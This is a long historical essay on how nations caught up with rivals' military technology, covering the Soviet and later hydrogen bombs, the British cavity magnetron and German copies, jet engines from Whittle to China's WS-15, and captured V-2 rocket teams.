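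The Soviets would have had to collect the debris first. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, a top-secret report by Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955), describes their work of March to June 1954 as the first systematic study of American fallout. All they had from Mike was a faint sample collected in March 1953, months after the test. Their aircraft detected nothing unusual over the Soviet Union until 20 March 1954, by which time the designers had found the two-stage idea or were about to. The chemists then concluded that the two-stage American bombs of 1954 resembled the single-stage Soviet layer cake. Kurchatov's team had no reason to hide a success from its own government, so the report is much better evidence than the three-year interval, which fits several explanations equally well.

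A Soviet physics journal printed a translation of Hirsch and Mathews's article in 1991, hoping to provoke a reply from the weapons designers. In a lecture two years later, Khariton and Smirnov rejected Western claims about the Soviet hydrogen bomb, according to *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993). The journal received its own reply, *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996), only after officials had lifted some restrictions. Khariton had directed the work and was hardly neutral, but the documents Goncharov cites show the idea developing step by step.

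### The home-grown idea

In January 1949 Sakharov had already suggested using an atomic explosion to compress a layer cake, but he did not know how to do it. From 1952 another physicist, Viktor Davidenko, kept urging the theorists to work on the problem, and their plan for 1953, drafted that January, included it. On 14 January 1954 Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich sent Khariton a sketch of a heavy box with an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a layer cake at the other. They still expected hot gas, rather than radiation, to compress it, and few of their colleagues were optimistic.

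On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Bravo, its most powerful bomb. Goncharov writes that the accounts of this explosion convinced Soviet scientists that an effective design existed. They had just abandoned the Tube and knew the limits of the layer cake, which eliminated nearly all the alternatives, so the effective design had to have two stages. Within weeks they had thought of using radiation. Nobody can say how much time Bravo saved them. Without it, the theorists might have needed a few more months or might have given up on the approach for years.

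Wellerstein and Geist also conclude that the Soviets found the design themselves and that spies contributed little. Even after building their own two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists were unsure whether the American ones worked in the same way, which would be odd if they had copied it. Wellerstein and Geist add that the security services never took the credit away from Sakharov, though they would have enjoyed doing so because he later became a dissident. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claimed in a book that an unidentified spy at Los Alamos had passed on the secret. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) notes that historians called their case sketchy. Given the Soviet documents, independent discovery is the best explanation, though Fuchs's information stimulated the work early on and the Bravo test did so later.

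### Why China overtook France

Three more countries followed, and not in the order in which they had built atomic bombs.

| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test | Time between the two | Lag behind Mike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | 3 years 1 month |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 (disputed) | 4 years 7 months | 4 years 6 months |
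| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | 14 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | 15 years 10 months |

Two of these dates are open to the same objection as the layer cake. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, a 1992 London Review of Books article by Norman Dombey and Eric Grove, questioned whether Britain's 1957 tests involved hydrogen bombs at all. It suggested that Britain had exploded large fission bombs, perhaps boosted ones, as Key Military's *Did Britain Dupe the World?* recounts. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) counts a test of 28 December 1966 as China's first hydrogen bomb test, which shortens the Chinese interval to two years and two months. The June 1967 test was the first at full power, with a yield of 3.3 megatons.

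Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the British had learned the secret from debris that the Americans shared with them after the Soviet test of November 1955, and had then needed about three years to build their own bomb. The dates do not fit this account well, since the British test of May 1957 came only 18 months after the Soviet one. Churchill had also told Eisenhower in January 1955 that British experts were confident they had the secret. He may have been too hopeful, in which case the debris could have corrected or confirmed what the British were already doing.

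Bethe called China's speed a puzzle he could not solve. Part of the explanation is that China started work on the hydrogen bomb long before its first atomic test. Zhang puts the whole programme at a little under seven years, so research must have begun around 1960. The 32 months between the first atomic and hydrogen bomb tests cover only the end of the programme. Chinese physicists searched foreign newspapers for clues. Liu Xiyao, who administered the project, said they obtained no secret data but benefited from published reports. De Geer wonders whether Soviet advisers had passed on the basic ideas before leaving, but he has no direct evidence.

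The French government, by contrast, did not support research on a hydrogen bomb until 1966, according to Billaud, who took part in it. If the full-scale effort dates from then, France needed less than three years, and most of its long interval was a start delay. In that case, the priority governments gave the bomb explains more of the order in which they got it than their physicists' ability does. It doesn't prove that French physicists were faster than Chinese ones, because a few of them had worked on the problem earlier and, after China's test of 1967, they had one more example to encourage them than China had in 1960. Resources differed along with priority. The Soviet design report of June 1955 credited 31 theoretical physicists, while the French researchers had spent years without official backing. France also wanted usable weapons, and NZPA-Reuter's *France Plans Early Nuclear Arms*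 reported in August 1968, after a two-megaton explosion, that its armed forces minister still expected to wait a few years for them.

France also had help from abroad, which Billaud says hastened the 1968 test. In 1967 Sir William Cook, who had directed Britain's thermonuclear research, reportedly approached the French military attaché in London and pointed the French towards the right design. Carayol, one of their own physicists, had already proposed it, but the project's leaders had not seen its value. Cook's hint mainly helped them see which of their own ideas to take seriously. Similar advice could have helped the Soviet designers in 1948, when Fuchs's scheme went into their files.

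## Radar and the cavity magnetron

Radar locates distant objects by sending out pulses of radio waves and timing their echoes. Britain, Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan, France, Italy and the Netherlands all developed it separately between 1934 and 1939, so no country clearly led and there was hardly any lag to measure. A significant lag began in 1940, when Britain produced the cavity magnetron, a tube that made much better radar possible. Germany matched it about two and a half years later, after capturing one. The Soviet Union and Japan had built similar tubes before Britain did, but gained little from them.

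### Why so many countries had radar

The eight countries started with much the same knowledge. Heinrich Hertz had shown in the late nineteenth century that metal objects reflect radio waves, and the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer built a simple ship detector in 1904. By the 1930s the radio industry was making most of the necessary parts, and Brittain's *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* recounts how researchers using short radio waves noticed echoes from passing ships and aircraft. Bombers were also becoming faster, which gave every air force the same reason to want early warning.

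In 1933 Rudolf Kühnhold, a scientist working for the German navy, used a tube from the Dutch company Philips in his first radar trials, according to *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013). An American army engineer tested a set with a wavelength of 9 centimetres on ships entering New York Bay in August 1934. Neither experiment led directly to a short-wave radar, because the tubes of the time were too weak. The British coastal stations of 1939 used waves more than 10 metres long, and could detect a high-flying aircraft about 150 miles away.

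### Why short waves mattered

The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, an antenna one metre across gives a beam about 6 degrees wide. At 1.5 metres, the wavelength of Britain's early airborne radar, the same beam would need an antenna 15 metres across. Aircraft could not carry one, so their radars sent out a broad beam that also hit the ground. The ground echo hid any target farther away than the aircraft's height, so a night fighter flying at 3,000 metres could detect targets only within 3 kilometres.

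Mark Oliphant, who ran the radar work in Birmingham University's physics department, wanted a tube that would produce a kilowatt at 10 centimetres. Most of his group worked on the klystron, a recent American invention. John Randall and Harry Boot were building detectors instead, and needed a source of short waves to test them. *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (Redhead, 2001) describes how they settled the design of a new magnetron in one afternoon in November 1939.

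In a magnetron, electrons leave a hot cathode in the centre of a hollow metal anode, and a magnetic field makes them circle. Randall and Boot gave their copper anode six cavities. As the electrons pass the openings, they make the cavities resonate, much as blowing across the top of a bottle produces a note. The size of the cavities determines the wavelength. On 21 February 1940 the device produced 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres, about a hundred times the power previously available at that wavelength.

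The cavity magnetron was a laboratory apparatus, sealed with wax and attached to a vacuum pump, until Eric Megaw's team at the General Electric Company (GEC), a British firm, turned it into a sealed tube that an aircraft could carry. Megaw ran it in short bursts at very high voltage and gave it a large cathode coated with oxide. He knew that such a cathode would survive in a magnetron because Maurice Ponte, a French physicist, had brought him a French magnetron with one in early May 1940. GEC's twelfth tube, tested in August, produced about 10 kilowatts, and by September the company had reached 100 kilowatts.

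### The gift to America

Churchill approved a mission to North America on 9 August 1940. Henry Tizard, the Air Ministry's chief scientific adviser, was to offer Britain's military secrets to the United States and Canada in the hope of getting help with technology and production. His colleagues took magnetron No. 12 across the Atlantic and showed it to American scientists in Washington on 19 September. On 6 October it worked on the first try at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T.

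The next day a senior manager at Bell summoned one of the British visitors to a frosty meeting. Bell's engineers had X-rayed the tube and found eight cavities, but the drawings showed six. Megaw, reached by telephone in England, was also puzzled until he remembered that he had changed the design and forgotten to have the drawings revised. A rival working from stolen drawings could not have asked him to explain the discrepancy.

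Bell delivered its first five copies by 2 December, less than eleven weeks after the Americans first saw the tube. Northern Electric in Montreal had satisfactory copies early in February 1941, although nobody in Canada had known about such magnetrons before September 1940. The British kept sharing improvements. In September 1941 they found that connecting alternate segments of the anode made the tube more stable and, in one comparison, raised its efficiency from 12 to 55 percent. Oliphant, who was then in the United States, told the American and Canadian manufacturers, who adopted the change at once.

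Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, wrote in his diary that the British disclosures let the United States start two years ahead of where it had been. He was repeating the view of an excited scientist, but it is plausible. Arthur Samuel, one of the Bell experts who discussed the British tube that October, had applied for a patent on a four-cavity magnetron in 1934, but almost six years later his laboratory still had no tube comparable to the British one.

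The two British manufacturers had made 2,000 magnetrons by the end of 1941. By the end of the war, according to the Imperial War Museums, Britain, the United States and Canada had made well over a million.

### The set from Rotterdam

One of the new radars, H2S, showed a bomber's crew a rough map of the ground beneath them. Using it over Germany meant the Germans would eventually recover a magnetron. The astronomer Bernard Lovell, who helped create H2S, recalled that a visiting American delegation told the British in 1942 that they would lose the war if they took that risk.

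On the night of 2 February 1943, a bomber carrying the British H2S radar crashed near Rotterdam, and the charge meant to destroy the radar failed to explode. Within three weeks the Germans had formed a committee with wide powers, which immediately ordered six exact copies of the radar and receivers to detect it. Bauer (2009) follows the committee's work through its minutes in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*.

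| Date | German progress | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| By 17 March 1943 | Copy of the magnetron | 6 weeks |
| By 19 May 1943 | First copied radar working; five Naxos warning receivers with the navy, probably for trials | 3½ months |
| September 1943 | Naxos in regular service | 7 months |
| By 1 July 1944 | About 35 sets of Berlin A, a redesigned radar, delivered | 17 months |
| April 1945 | Berlin radar for night fighters in service | 26 months |

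The warning receiver reached the forces long before the radar because it was much simpler, needing no magnetron to pick up the British transmissions. In October 1943 a Naxos on a test tower detected bombers 180 to 200 kilometres away. By July 1944 a senior British signals officer was recommending that crews leave H2S switched off until they were within 40 miles of enemy territory. The Germans had thus reduced the value of the British lead well before they had a comparable radar in service.

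The German magnetron was rated at 10 kilowatts, the same as GEC's tube No. 12 of August 1940. The Germans matched that tube in March 1943, a lag of about 31 months. If their full-scale effort began with the committee's first meeting on 22 February 1943, the start delay was 30 months and the build time about three weeks. Bauer infers the March date from a comparison of two tubes in the minutes, but by 19 May, within 15 weeks of the crash, the Germans had delivered four magnetrons, working from wreckage. Bell had needed almost 11 weeks to deliver five, with a working specimen, drawings and British advisers.

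### Why the copied radar was late

Germany copied a few magnetrons quickly but was slow to make hundreds. In June 1943 two factories together produced five or six a week. By September bombing had left one of them, the Sanitas Works, in ruins, and in December the other could deliver only five a month. Bauer estimates from serial numbers that Germany made up to 1,000 in all, about a thousandth of the Allied total. Many were also poorly made. *LMS10 versus CV64*, a commentary on a British test report, describes considerable machining faults in copies from late 1944 or early 1945.

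The magnetron was also only one part of the radar. German engineers lacked good crystal diodes for detecting 10-centimetre echoes, a reliable oscillator for the receiver, strong permanent magnets and test equipment. Every British display tube they had found by October 1943 was broken, so they had to study the screen's slow-fading coating from fragments. The first copied radar flew in the summer of 1943 with a range of 6 kilometres, when the committee thought at least 20 should have been possible. The fourth reached 60 to 70 kilometres by October. The engineers were learning, but there were too few of them. In March 1944 the air force's Field Marshal Milch decided to transfer 150 engineers to industry, where they would work on radar during the week and attend lectures at weekends.

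German designers meanwhile adapted the radar to their smaller aircraft as Berlin A, which was half the size of H2S and weighed 60 percent less. Bauer estimates that Germany built about 500 sets, of which perhaps 100 were operational when the war ended. The air force rarely used them, because by the autumn of 1944 it was mainly defending Germany and had little use for a radar that mapped enemy cities. The navy had some success with its version.

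Germany's lag in magnetron power was 31 months at 10 kilowatts and about 46 months at 100 kilowatts. GEC reached 100 kilowatts in September 1940. Telefunken, the main German radar company, had built a tube of that power by October 1943 but had no equipment strong enough to test it, and it finished the research only in July 1944. Bauer concludes that Germany finally bridged the gap, citing a 1945 British report that it began to close around the end of 1944. This is fair for the basic 9-centimetre radar but not for the power of the tubes.

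### The earlier magnetrons

Two Soviet researchers in Leningrad, Alekseev and Malairov, built magnetrons with several cavities in a solid copper anode in 1936 and 1937. A four-cavity version produced about 300 watts at a wavelength of 9 or 10 centimetres, not much less than Randall and Boot's first device. They published the work in April 1940, two months after the Birmingham test, and an American journal printed a translation in 1944. Redhead found no sign that any Soviet radar used the tube.

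Japan was ahead of Britain too. The navy and the Japan Radio Company had worked together on magnetrons since 1933, and in April 1939 the engineer Shigeru Nakajima produced an eight-cavity tube that gave 500 watts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. When he saw an early British magnetron in a London museum in 1953, he could not at first tell it from his own. The Japanese had kept their work secret, so it did not influence the British design. Randall and Boot did not know about the Soviet work either.

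Britain was the third country to build a cavity magnetron giving a few hundred watts at 10 centimetres. But nobody in 1939 had a compact, powerful, pulsed version that factories could make in large numbers, as Grant, Watts and Thompson point out in *Microwave energy generation advances which enabled the development of WWII airborne radar*. The cathode in the Soviet tube burned out at higher power, a problem its inventors never solved. In Britain, Megaw solved it within a few months, with French help. Japan had an all-metal tube much like the British one in 1941, but too little magnet material and factory capacity to make many.

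Britain also had a use for the tube. Its scientists had been asking for short-wave airborne radar before the magnetron existed, and the government had made radar its top scientific priority. Lovell, in *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*, supposes that the Soviets had no comparable reason to make a laboratory device fit for aircraft. Decades later, the Soviets again did not exploit a discovery they had published, which American engineers used to design stealth aircraft.

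Germany also had the idea of the cavity magnetron. Blanchard and colleagues list Telefunken patents on it from 1935 and 1938. Otto Hachenberg, a Telefunken engineer who examined the Rotterdam wreck, wrote in a secret 1943 report that the British tube was a copy of a Russian patent. Redhead writes that Germany had done no work on cavity magnetrons and that the captured one astonished the Germans. The patents show that he is wrong about the idea, but German engineers could have known the principle and still been surprised by the captured tube's power. They already had good radars at around 50 centimetres and, according to Bauer's earlier paper, *Some Aspects of German Airborne Radar Technology, 1942 to 1945* (2006), they considered such wavelengths sufficient.

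Hachenberg told Lovell in the 1970s that Hitler had ordered the engineers to ignore the magnetron and carry on with existing equipment. This can hardly be true of the period after the Rotterdam crash, when the committee received generous support, but it could explain earlier neglect. Britain nearly made the same choice in 1940, when the head of its radar research establishment received orders to put all his staff onto existing sets. His deputy persuaded him to let a small group continue working on centimetre waves.

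Since the Germans already knew the principle, Lovell came to doubt that the secrecy had been worthwhile. In *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, he estimates that it delayed British use of the magnetron by six months and led to the loss of nearly a million tons of merchant shipping, which aircraft with the new radar could have protected from submarines. But the Germans began their crash programme only after they found a working set, so if the British had lost one over Germany earlier, the Germans would probably have started earlier. His case is stronger for the aircraft that hunted submarines, because if one crashed in the Atlantic, its radar would usually have sunk with it.

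## Jet engines captured, bought and copied

Britain and Germany developed the jet engine separately in the 1930s. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on foreign engine designs for their first jets. The Americans received a British engine in October 1941, built a modified version, and flew a jet aircraft a year later. The Soviet Union used captured German engines in 1946, then bought better ones from Britain and copied them for the MiG-15 fighter. China has had modern foreign fighter engines to study for more than thirty years, but as of December 2026 it is still unclear how closely its engines in regular service match one that the United States has used since 2005.

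A turbojet, the simplest kind of jet engine, draws in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and drives the hot gas out of the back, which pushes the aircraft forward. The escaping gas spins a turbine, a wheel edged with blades, which turns the compressor through a shaft. The blades must withstand very hot gas while spinning very fast. The first engine built by the British inventor Frank Whittle eventually reached 17,750 revolutions per minute, according to This Day in Aviation. At that speed, a gram of metal 20 centimetres from the shaft pulls outwards as hard as a 70-kilogram weight. Hot metal under such a load slowly stretches, which engineers call creep, until the blade scrapes the casing or snaps. Running the engine cooler makes the blades last longer but reduces thrust, so the quality of the metal largely determines how much power an engine can give and for how long.

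### Whittle and von Ohain

Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, patented a jet engine in 1930 and helped to found a company, Power Jets, in January 1936. Hans von Ohain had the idea in 1933 as a student at Göttingen and later said he had not known that many people had thought of it before him. He read and criticised Whittle's patents before filing his own in 1935, so the two efforts were not completely independent. But a patent describes only an arrangement of parts, and both men still had to get an engine to work. Whittle's tests showed that his compressor was inefficient and his fuel burned badly.

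| Milestone | Britain | Germany | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engine run | April 1937 | September 1937 | Germany 5 months behind |
| First flight | 15 May 1941 | 27 August 1939 | Britain almost 21 months behind |
| First jet fighters on operations | July 1944 | July 1944 | Days |

Germany's lag on the first row is arguably longer than the table shows, because von Ohain's first engine burned hydrogen and his liquid-fuelled one came later. Money explains much of Britain's lag on the second row. The aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel privately funded von Ohain's engine and the aircraft it powered, while the British Air Ministry took little interest in Whittle's work until a demonstration in June 1939. Heinkel's engine flew first but had too little thrust to be useful.

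The last row depends on what counts as service. An RAF squadron began flying Gloster Meteors on operations in late July 1944, within days of the first combat by a German Messerschmitt Me 262. The German aircraft belonged to a trials unit, and the first regular Me 262 fighter unit followed in the autumn, so by a stricter standard Britain was a few months ahead. Germany had matched Britain in getting a jet fighter to the front, but its engines wore out much sooner. Germany was short of the metals that make steel resist heat, and the Junkers engine in the Me 262 lasted only about 10 to 25 hours, while the Meteor's engines could run for well over a hundred hours between overhauls.

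### A British engine in Massachusetts

General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, saw Whittle's engine in April 1941. According to Air Force Magazine's *It's Only a Prop* (1995), the Americans had no time for original research, so they copied and improved the engine. According to the U.S. Air Force's *P-59 Airacomet*, Arnold ordered a jet aircraft on 4 September, with Bell building the aircraft and General Electric (GE) the engine. On 1 October a bomber carried one of Whittle's engines, drawings of a more powerful model and a small team of Power Jets engineers to the United States.

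GE ran its own version on 18 March 1942, less than six months after the engine arrived, according to GE Aerospace's *The turbojet engine that launched the U.S., GE into the jet age*. Bell's aircraft flew on 1 October 1942, a year after the engine's arrival. That was 16 and a half months after Britain's first flight and 37 months after Germany's. Measured against Britain, the start delay was under four months and the build time was almost 13 months.

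GE had advantages that most copyists lack. It could consult the inventor's engineers, as Bell Telephone Laboratories could with the magnetron. It had also made turbosuperchargers since the First World War. These use a turbine in an aircraft engine's hot exhaust to compress the engine's intake air, so GE already knew a lot about making turbine wheels that survive heat.

The copy gave the United States a start in jets but did not make it Britain's equal. Bell built 66 of the aircraft, and none saw combat, although the air force valued them for training and for the data they provided. GE's first engine produced about 1,250 pounds of thrust. Rolls-Royce ran the Nene, designed to produce 5,000 pounds, in October 1944, about two and a half years after GE's engine first ran. The American firm Pratt & Whitney later built more than 1,100 Nenes under licence, mainly for the US Navy's Panther fighter.

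### The Soviet Union's two sets of engines

The Soviet engineer Arkhip Lyulka had begun designing a jet engine before the war, but the German invasion interrupted him. On 24 April 1946 the Soviet Union flew its first two jet fighters, the MiG-9 and the Yak-15, with German BMW and Junkers engines. This was almost 80 months after Heinkel's flight, but less than a year after Germany's surrender. Soviet factories later copied both engines. The German designs were advanced, but their makers had adapted them to wartime metal shortages, and the engines wore out quickly.

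In the same spring Moscow ordered 20 engines from Rolls-Royce, a mix of Nenes and smaller Derwents. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* describes the argument in London. Britain was deep in debt and needed Soviet timber, and Rolls-Royce, which was already working on far more powerful engines, was confident of staying several steps ahead of any customer. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, called the idea mad and warned that the Soviets could be producing copies in as little as three to five years, but Clement Attlee, the prime minister, approved the sale. Britain delivered 35 Nenes and 30 Derwents between 1946 and 1948, according to Flight International's report of a parliamentary debate in the early 1950s.

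The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* notes that the engines came with technical documents but that the Soviets used their own methods to manufacture copies. Vladimir Klimov's design bureau converted the Derwent's drawings to metric units and analysed its materials fairly quickly. The turbine blades were harder to copy because Rolls-Royce made them from Nimonic 80, an alloy of nickel and chromium that resists heat and creep. Klimov's engineers found a Soviet alloy that matched its resistance to heat but not to creep. Their first copy was running on the test bench by 31 December 1947, but the fuel burned unevenly and cracked the combustion chambers. Changes the engineers had made to suit Soviet production may have caused this, as they lacked the materials and methods to make an exact copy.

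The Soviets overcame enough of these difficulties to put the engines into production. According to Smithsonian magazine, the first production MiG-15s had Soviet copies of the Nene 18 months after the first shipment. By October 1949, about three and a half years after Moscow placed its order, the fighter had reached Soviet squadrons and factories were making the engine in quantity. That was near the short end of Bevin's range. The Soviets also improved the engine. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the US Air Force's chief of staff, told a secret Senate hearing in 1951 that their version was "superior to any jet engine we have today".

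The purchase may have saved the Soviet Union about two years. In the debate that Flight International reported, a minister said that Britain had led by some five years in 1946, and a fellow minister had put the loss from the sale at about two. These figures fit the dates, since a five-year lead in 1946 would have lasted until 1951 and the copy was in mass production in 1949. But both men belonged to a Conservative government that had good reason to make its Labour predecessor's sale look damaging. The five-year lead was also an estimate made with little knowledge of what Lyulka and others were doing. If two years is right, the sale mattered a great deal, because the Korean War began in June 1950 and MiG-15s outclassed every American fighter there except the F-86 Sabre.

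The sale made the British and American governments much more careful about jet engines. When Britain wanted to export its Comet airliner in the early 1950s, the Americans feared that the Soviets would copy its new Rolls-Royce Avon engines and put them in long-range bombers. Britain drew up rules requiring British technicians to maintain the engines for their first 18 months and spares abroad to stay in British-supervised buildings, and considered chaining the spares to the floor. On May Day 1954, large new Soviet bombers flew over Moscow with engines of the same general type as the Avon, apparently more powerful. Smithsonian magazine concludes that the Soviets had not needed Western engines. This is true of the Avon but less convincing for the Nene, because by 1954 Soviet factories had spent more than five years learning to mass-produce jet engines from a British model.

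### China and the engine that lasts

In the 1950s China built the Soviet version of the Nene under licence. Fighter engines had changed greatly by the time China tried to make a modern one. Most were turbofans, in which some of the air bypasses the hot core. In the best of them, the gas reaching the turbine was hotter than the melting point of the blades. The blades survive because cooler air flows through narrow channels inside them and a coating shields the surface. Manufacturers also cast each blade as a single crystal so that it creeps (slowly stretches under load) much less. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, which slide past one another at high temperatures.

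China began buying Russian Su-27 fighters in the early 1990s and so obtained their AL-31 engine, which bears Lyulka's initials and had entered Soviet service in the mid-1980s. China's own engine in that class, the WS-10, first ran in the 1990s and was reportedly based on the CFM56, a Western airliner engine. Chinese media reported that factories made 266 WS-10s between 2010 and 2012. China therefore took almost two decades after obtaining the AL-31 to make a comparable engine in large numbers, and it continued to use Russian engines after that.

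China could not get what it lacked by taking the engines apart. An engineer with a foreign blade can measure it, X-ray its channels and analyse its alloy, but cannot tell from it how fast the maker cooled the mould, how many castings it rejected, or which tiny flaws are harmless and which will cause a crack after 500 hours. Firms learn these things over years of production, and much of the knowledge is tacit. Levin and colleagues found a milder form of this limit to dismantling when they surveyed executives.

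Durability is especially hard to copy because it takes a long time to measure. A new engine can reach its design thrust on the first day of testing, but nobody knows whether it will last a thousand hours until several engines have run for a long time under realistic conditions. If a blade fails at 600 hours, the engineers must change the casting or the cooling and start again. A rival with perfect drawings would still have to do much of this testing and redesign with blades from its own foundries.

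Klimov's engineers had a simpler task. The Derwent's blades had no cooling channels and did not need to be single crystals, and a fighter engine of the 1940s did not have to last long. This fits the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli's argument that weapons have become harder to copy as they have grown more complex. But China's long lag may have been partly a choice. It could buy Russian engines for decades, so it had less reason to hurry than Stalin, who could not rely on Britain to keep selling him engines.

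China has moved gradually from Russian engines to its own. Its J-20 stealth fighter first flew with Russian engines. A version with Chinese engines made its public debut in 2021 (Li, 2026, *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S*). The navy is now making the same change. Lenta.ru's *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (2026) describes a carrier fighter, the J-15T, on which Chinese engines have replaced the Russian AL-31.

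A more ambitious engine, the WS-15, is meant to let the J-20 cruise faster than sound without an afterburner, which uses fuel very quickly by burning extra in the exhaust. The American F-22 entered service with this ability in December 2005. The WS-15 first ran in 2006, and a J-20 prototype reportedly flew with two of them in 2023. It is unclear how many are now in service, according to *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026). A Chinese commentator quoted by Li says the existing engines already allow supersonic cruise, but gives no figures for speed or endurance. If China has yet to field an engine that can do it, it is at least 21 years behind the United States on this milestone, and the gap is still growing. The gap in thrust is much smaller, since the latest WS-10s reportedly produce 32,000 to 35,000 pounds, close to the F-22's engine.

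FlightGlobal quotes the US Department of War's December 2025 report on China's forces as predicting that "engine advancement will likely be gradual" while China works through the technical barriers that have delayed earlier projects. A year later China announced another powerful fighter engine, the Tianshan. According to *我国自研天山军用发动机亮相 硬核科技引领航发新台阶* (2026), the engine has single-crystal turbine blades and already powers advanced Chinese fighters. The announcement doesn't include its thrust or service life.

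On 4 December 2026, two upgraded J-20As used engines from the older WS-10 series in rehearsals for the Zhuhai air show. Newdick suggests that the WS-15 may still have problems, or that the air force may consider the latest WS-10 good enough.

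## German rocket teams, ICBMs and the first satellites

After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both learned from a captured German weapon, the V-2, how to build large rockets. In August 1957 the Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead from one superpower to the other, and in October it launched the first satellite. The United States matched the missile flight after 15 months and the satellite after four. But it had ICBMs ready for use about two months before the Soviet Union did, and by 1961 it had roughly ten times as many.

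Germany's V-2 rocket first flew successfully on 3 October 1942. It burned alcohol with liquid oxygen and could carry a one-tonne warhead about 300 kilometres. Its engine gave about 27 tonnes of thrust, while the most powerful Soviet rocket engine in service at the end of the war gave 1.5 tonnes. The gap had been much narrower in the early 1930s, when Soviet and German enthusiasts were doing similar work. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin's secret police arrested and shot the two heads of the main Soviet rocket institute, then imprisoned its leading engineers, Valentin Glushko and Sergei Korolev. The United States had no large rocket either, so in 1945 both countries were years behind Germany and could start from the V-2.

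Both also wanted to start at once. American officers had learned from Germany's V-1 and V-2 attacks how much science and technology now mattered in war, the historian Michael Neufeld writes in *Overcast, Paperclip, Osoaviakhim* (2013).

### Who got what

Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2's development, surrendered to the Americans with most of his senior colleagues and thirteen years' worth of documents. American troops removed parts for at least a hundred V-2s from Mittelwerk, the underground factory where concentration camp prisoners had built the missiles, before the Soviet army took over the area. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, von Braun and about 1,000 other engineers and family members moved into the American zone on 20 June 1945, just ahead of Soviet troops. The American programme for exploiting German specialists began that July as Project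 Overcast and became Project Paperclip in March 1946, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*.

The Soviet army got the German rocket sites. At Peenemünde, the test centre on the Baltic coast, Soviet engineers searched through piles of rubbish for anything useful. Mittelwerk still contained partly assembled missiles, and an underground store at Lehesten held more than fifty tested combustion chambers. One engineer found a missing set of V-2 drawings near Prague.

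The Soviets also wanted von Braun's people. Boris Chertok, a young engineer who later wrote a memoir of the Soviet rocket programme, sent agents into the American zone to offer them good pay and the chance to stay in Germany. The most important of the few who accepted was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's flight control system, whom the Soviets put in charge of hundreds of Germans. Few of the others had held senior posts at Peenemünde. The group's main job was to redraw the V-2's plans and restart production.

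The offer to stay in Germany lasted about a year. Early on 22 October 1946, Soviet soldiers woke the specialists and put them on trains to the Soviet Union. Smithsonian magazine reports up to 7,000 deportees, including families. Only about 500 were rocket engineers and their relatives, and most of the rest went to the aircraft and nuclear industries.

### A copy that trained an industry

Stalin wanted his engineers to copy the V-2 before they built anything of their own. Korolev, now free and in charge of long-range missiles, thought this was a waste of time and was already planning a rocket with twice the range. The copy, called the R-1, used only Soviet-made parts and first flew successfully on 10 October 1948. That was six years after the V-2's first success, but only 29 months after the May 1946 decree that set up the Soviet missile programme. Von Braun's group had taken about ten years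 to get from its first small rockets to the V-2.

The R-1 entered service in November 1950. By then its short range and poor accuracy made it of little use as a weapon, and its main value, according to War on the Rocks, was the experience Soviet engineers gained from making it. Soviet industry needed that experience for the R-2, Korolev's longer-range successor to the R-1, which required 24 research institutes and 90 industrial enterprises to work together.

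The Germans were most useful at the beginning. They explained gaps in the drawings, bartered food, tobacco and alcohol for missing components in the western zones, and helped with the first V-2 launches from Soviet territory in 1947. Most then worked on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake northwest of Moscow, where they designed missiles but could not test them. In April 1949 the armaments minister, Dmitry Ustinov, asked them to design a missile that could carry a three-tonne warhead 3,000 kilometres. Korolev's team was working to the same specification, and nobody told the Germans what happened to their design. The Soviets built none of the group's missiles, cut off its access to secret material in 1950, and sent most of the Germans home between 1951 and 1953.

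Korolev had opposed using the Germans from the start. Chertok told Smithsonian magazine that Korolev saw them as possible competitors. Glushko, who built the engines, also kept his distance from them.

### How much did the Germans matter?

After the Soviet ICBM flew, an official at NATO's headquarters reportedly said, "We captured the wrong Germans." Chertok rejected the idea that the Germans were responsible, writing that the missile, the R-7, bore no German "birth marks". Olaf Przybilski, a historian in Dresden, disagrees, because the R-7 had conical parts much like those in several of Gröttrup's designs. According to Smithsonian magazine, the German group's ideas influenced Soviet designers and sped up their work.

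Chertok has the better case on the R-7 itself. It burned kerosene instead of alcohol and had four boosters strapped around a central rocket, an arrangement that the Soviet engineer Mikhail Tikhonravov had been studying since 1947. The boosters tapered to a point where they joined the central rocket, but that is a sensible shape for the purpose and needn't have come from the Germans. The Germans may have had some influence on the steering. They had proposed doing without the graphite vanes that steered the V-2 from inside its exhaust, and the R-7 used small steering engines instead. But nearly all of them had left by November 1953, six months before the Soviet government approved the R-7. Chertok was defending his colleagues' work, but he had also recruited the Germans and supported bringing them to the Soviet Union, so he had less reason than Korolev to belittle them.

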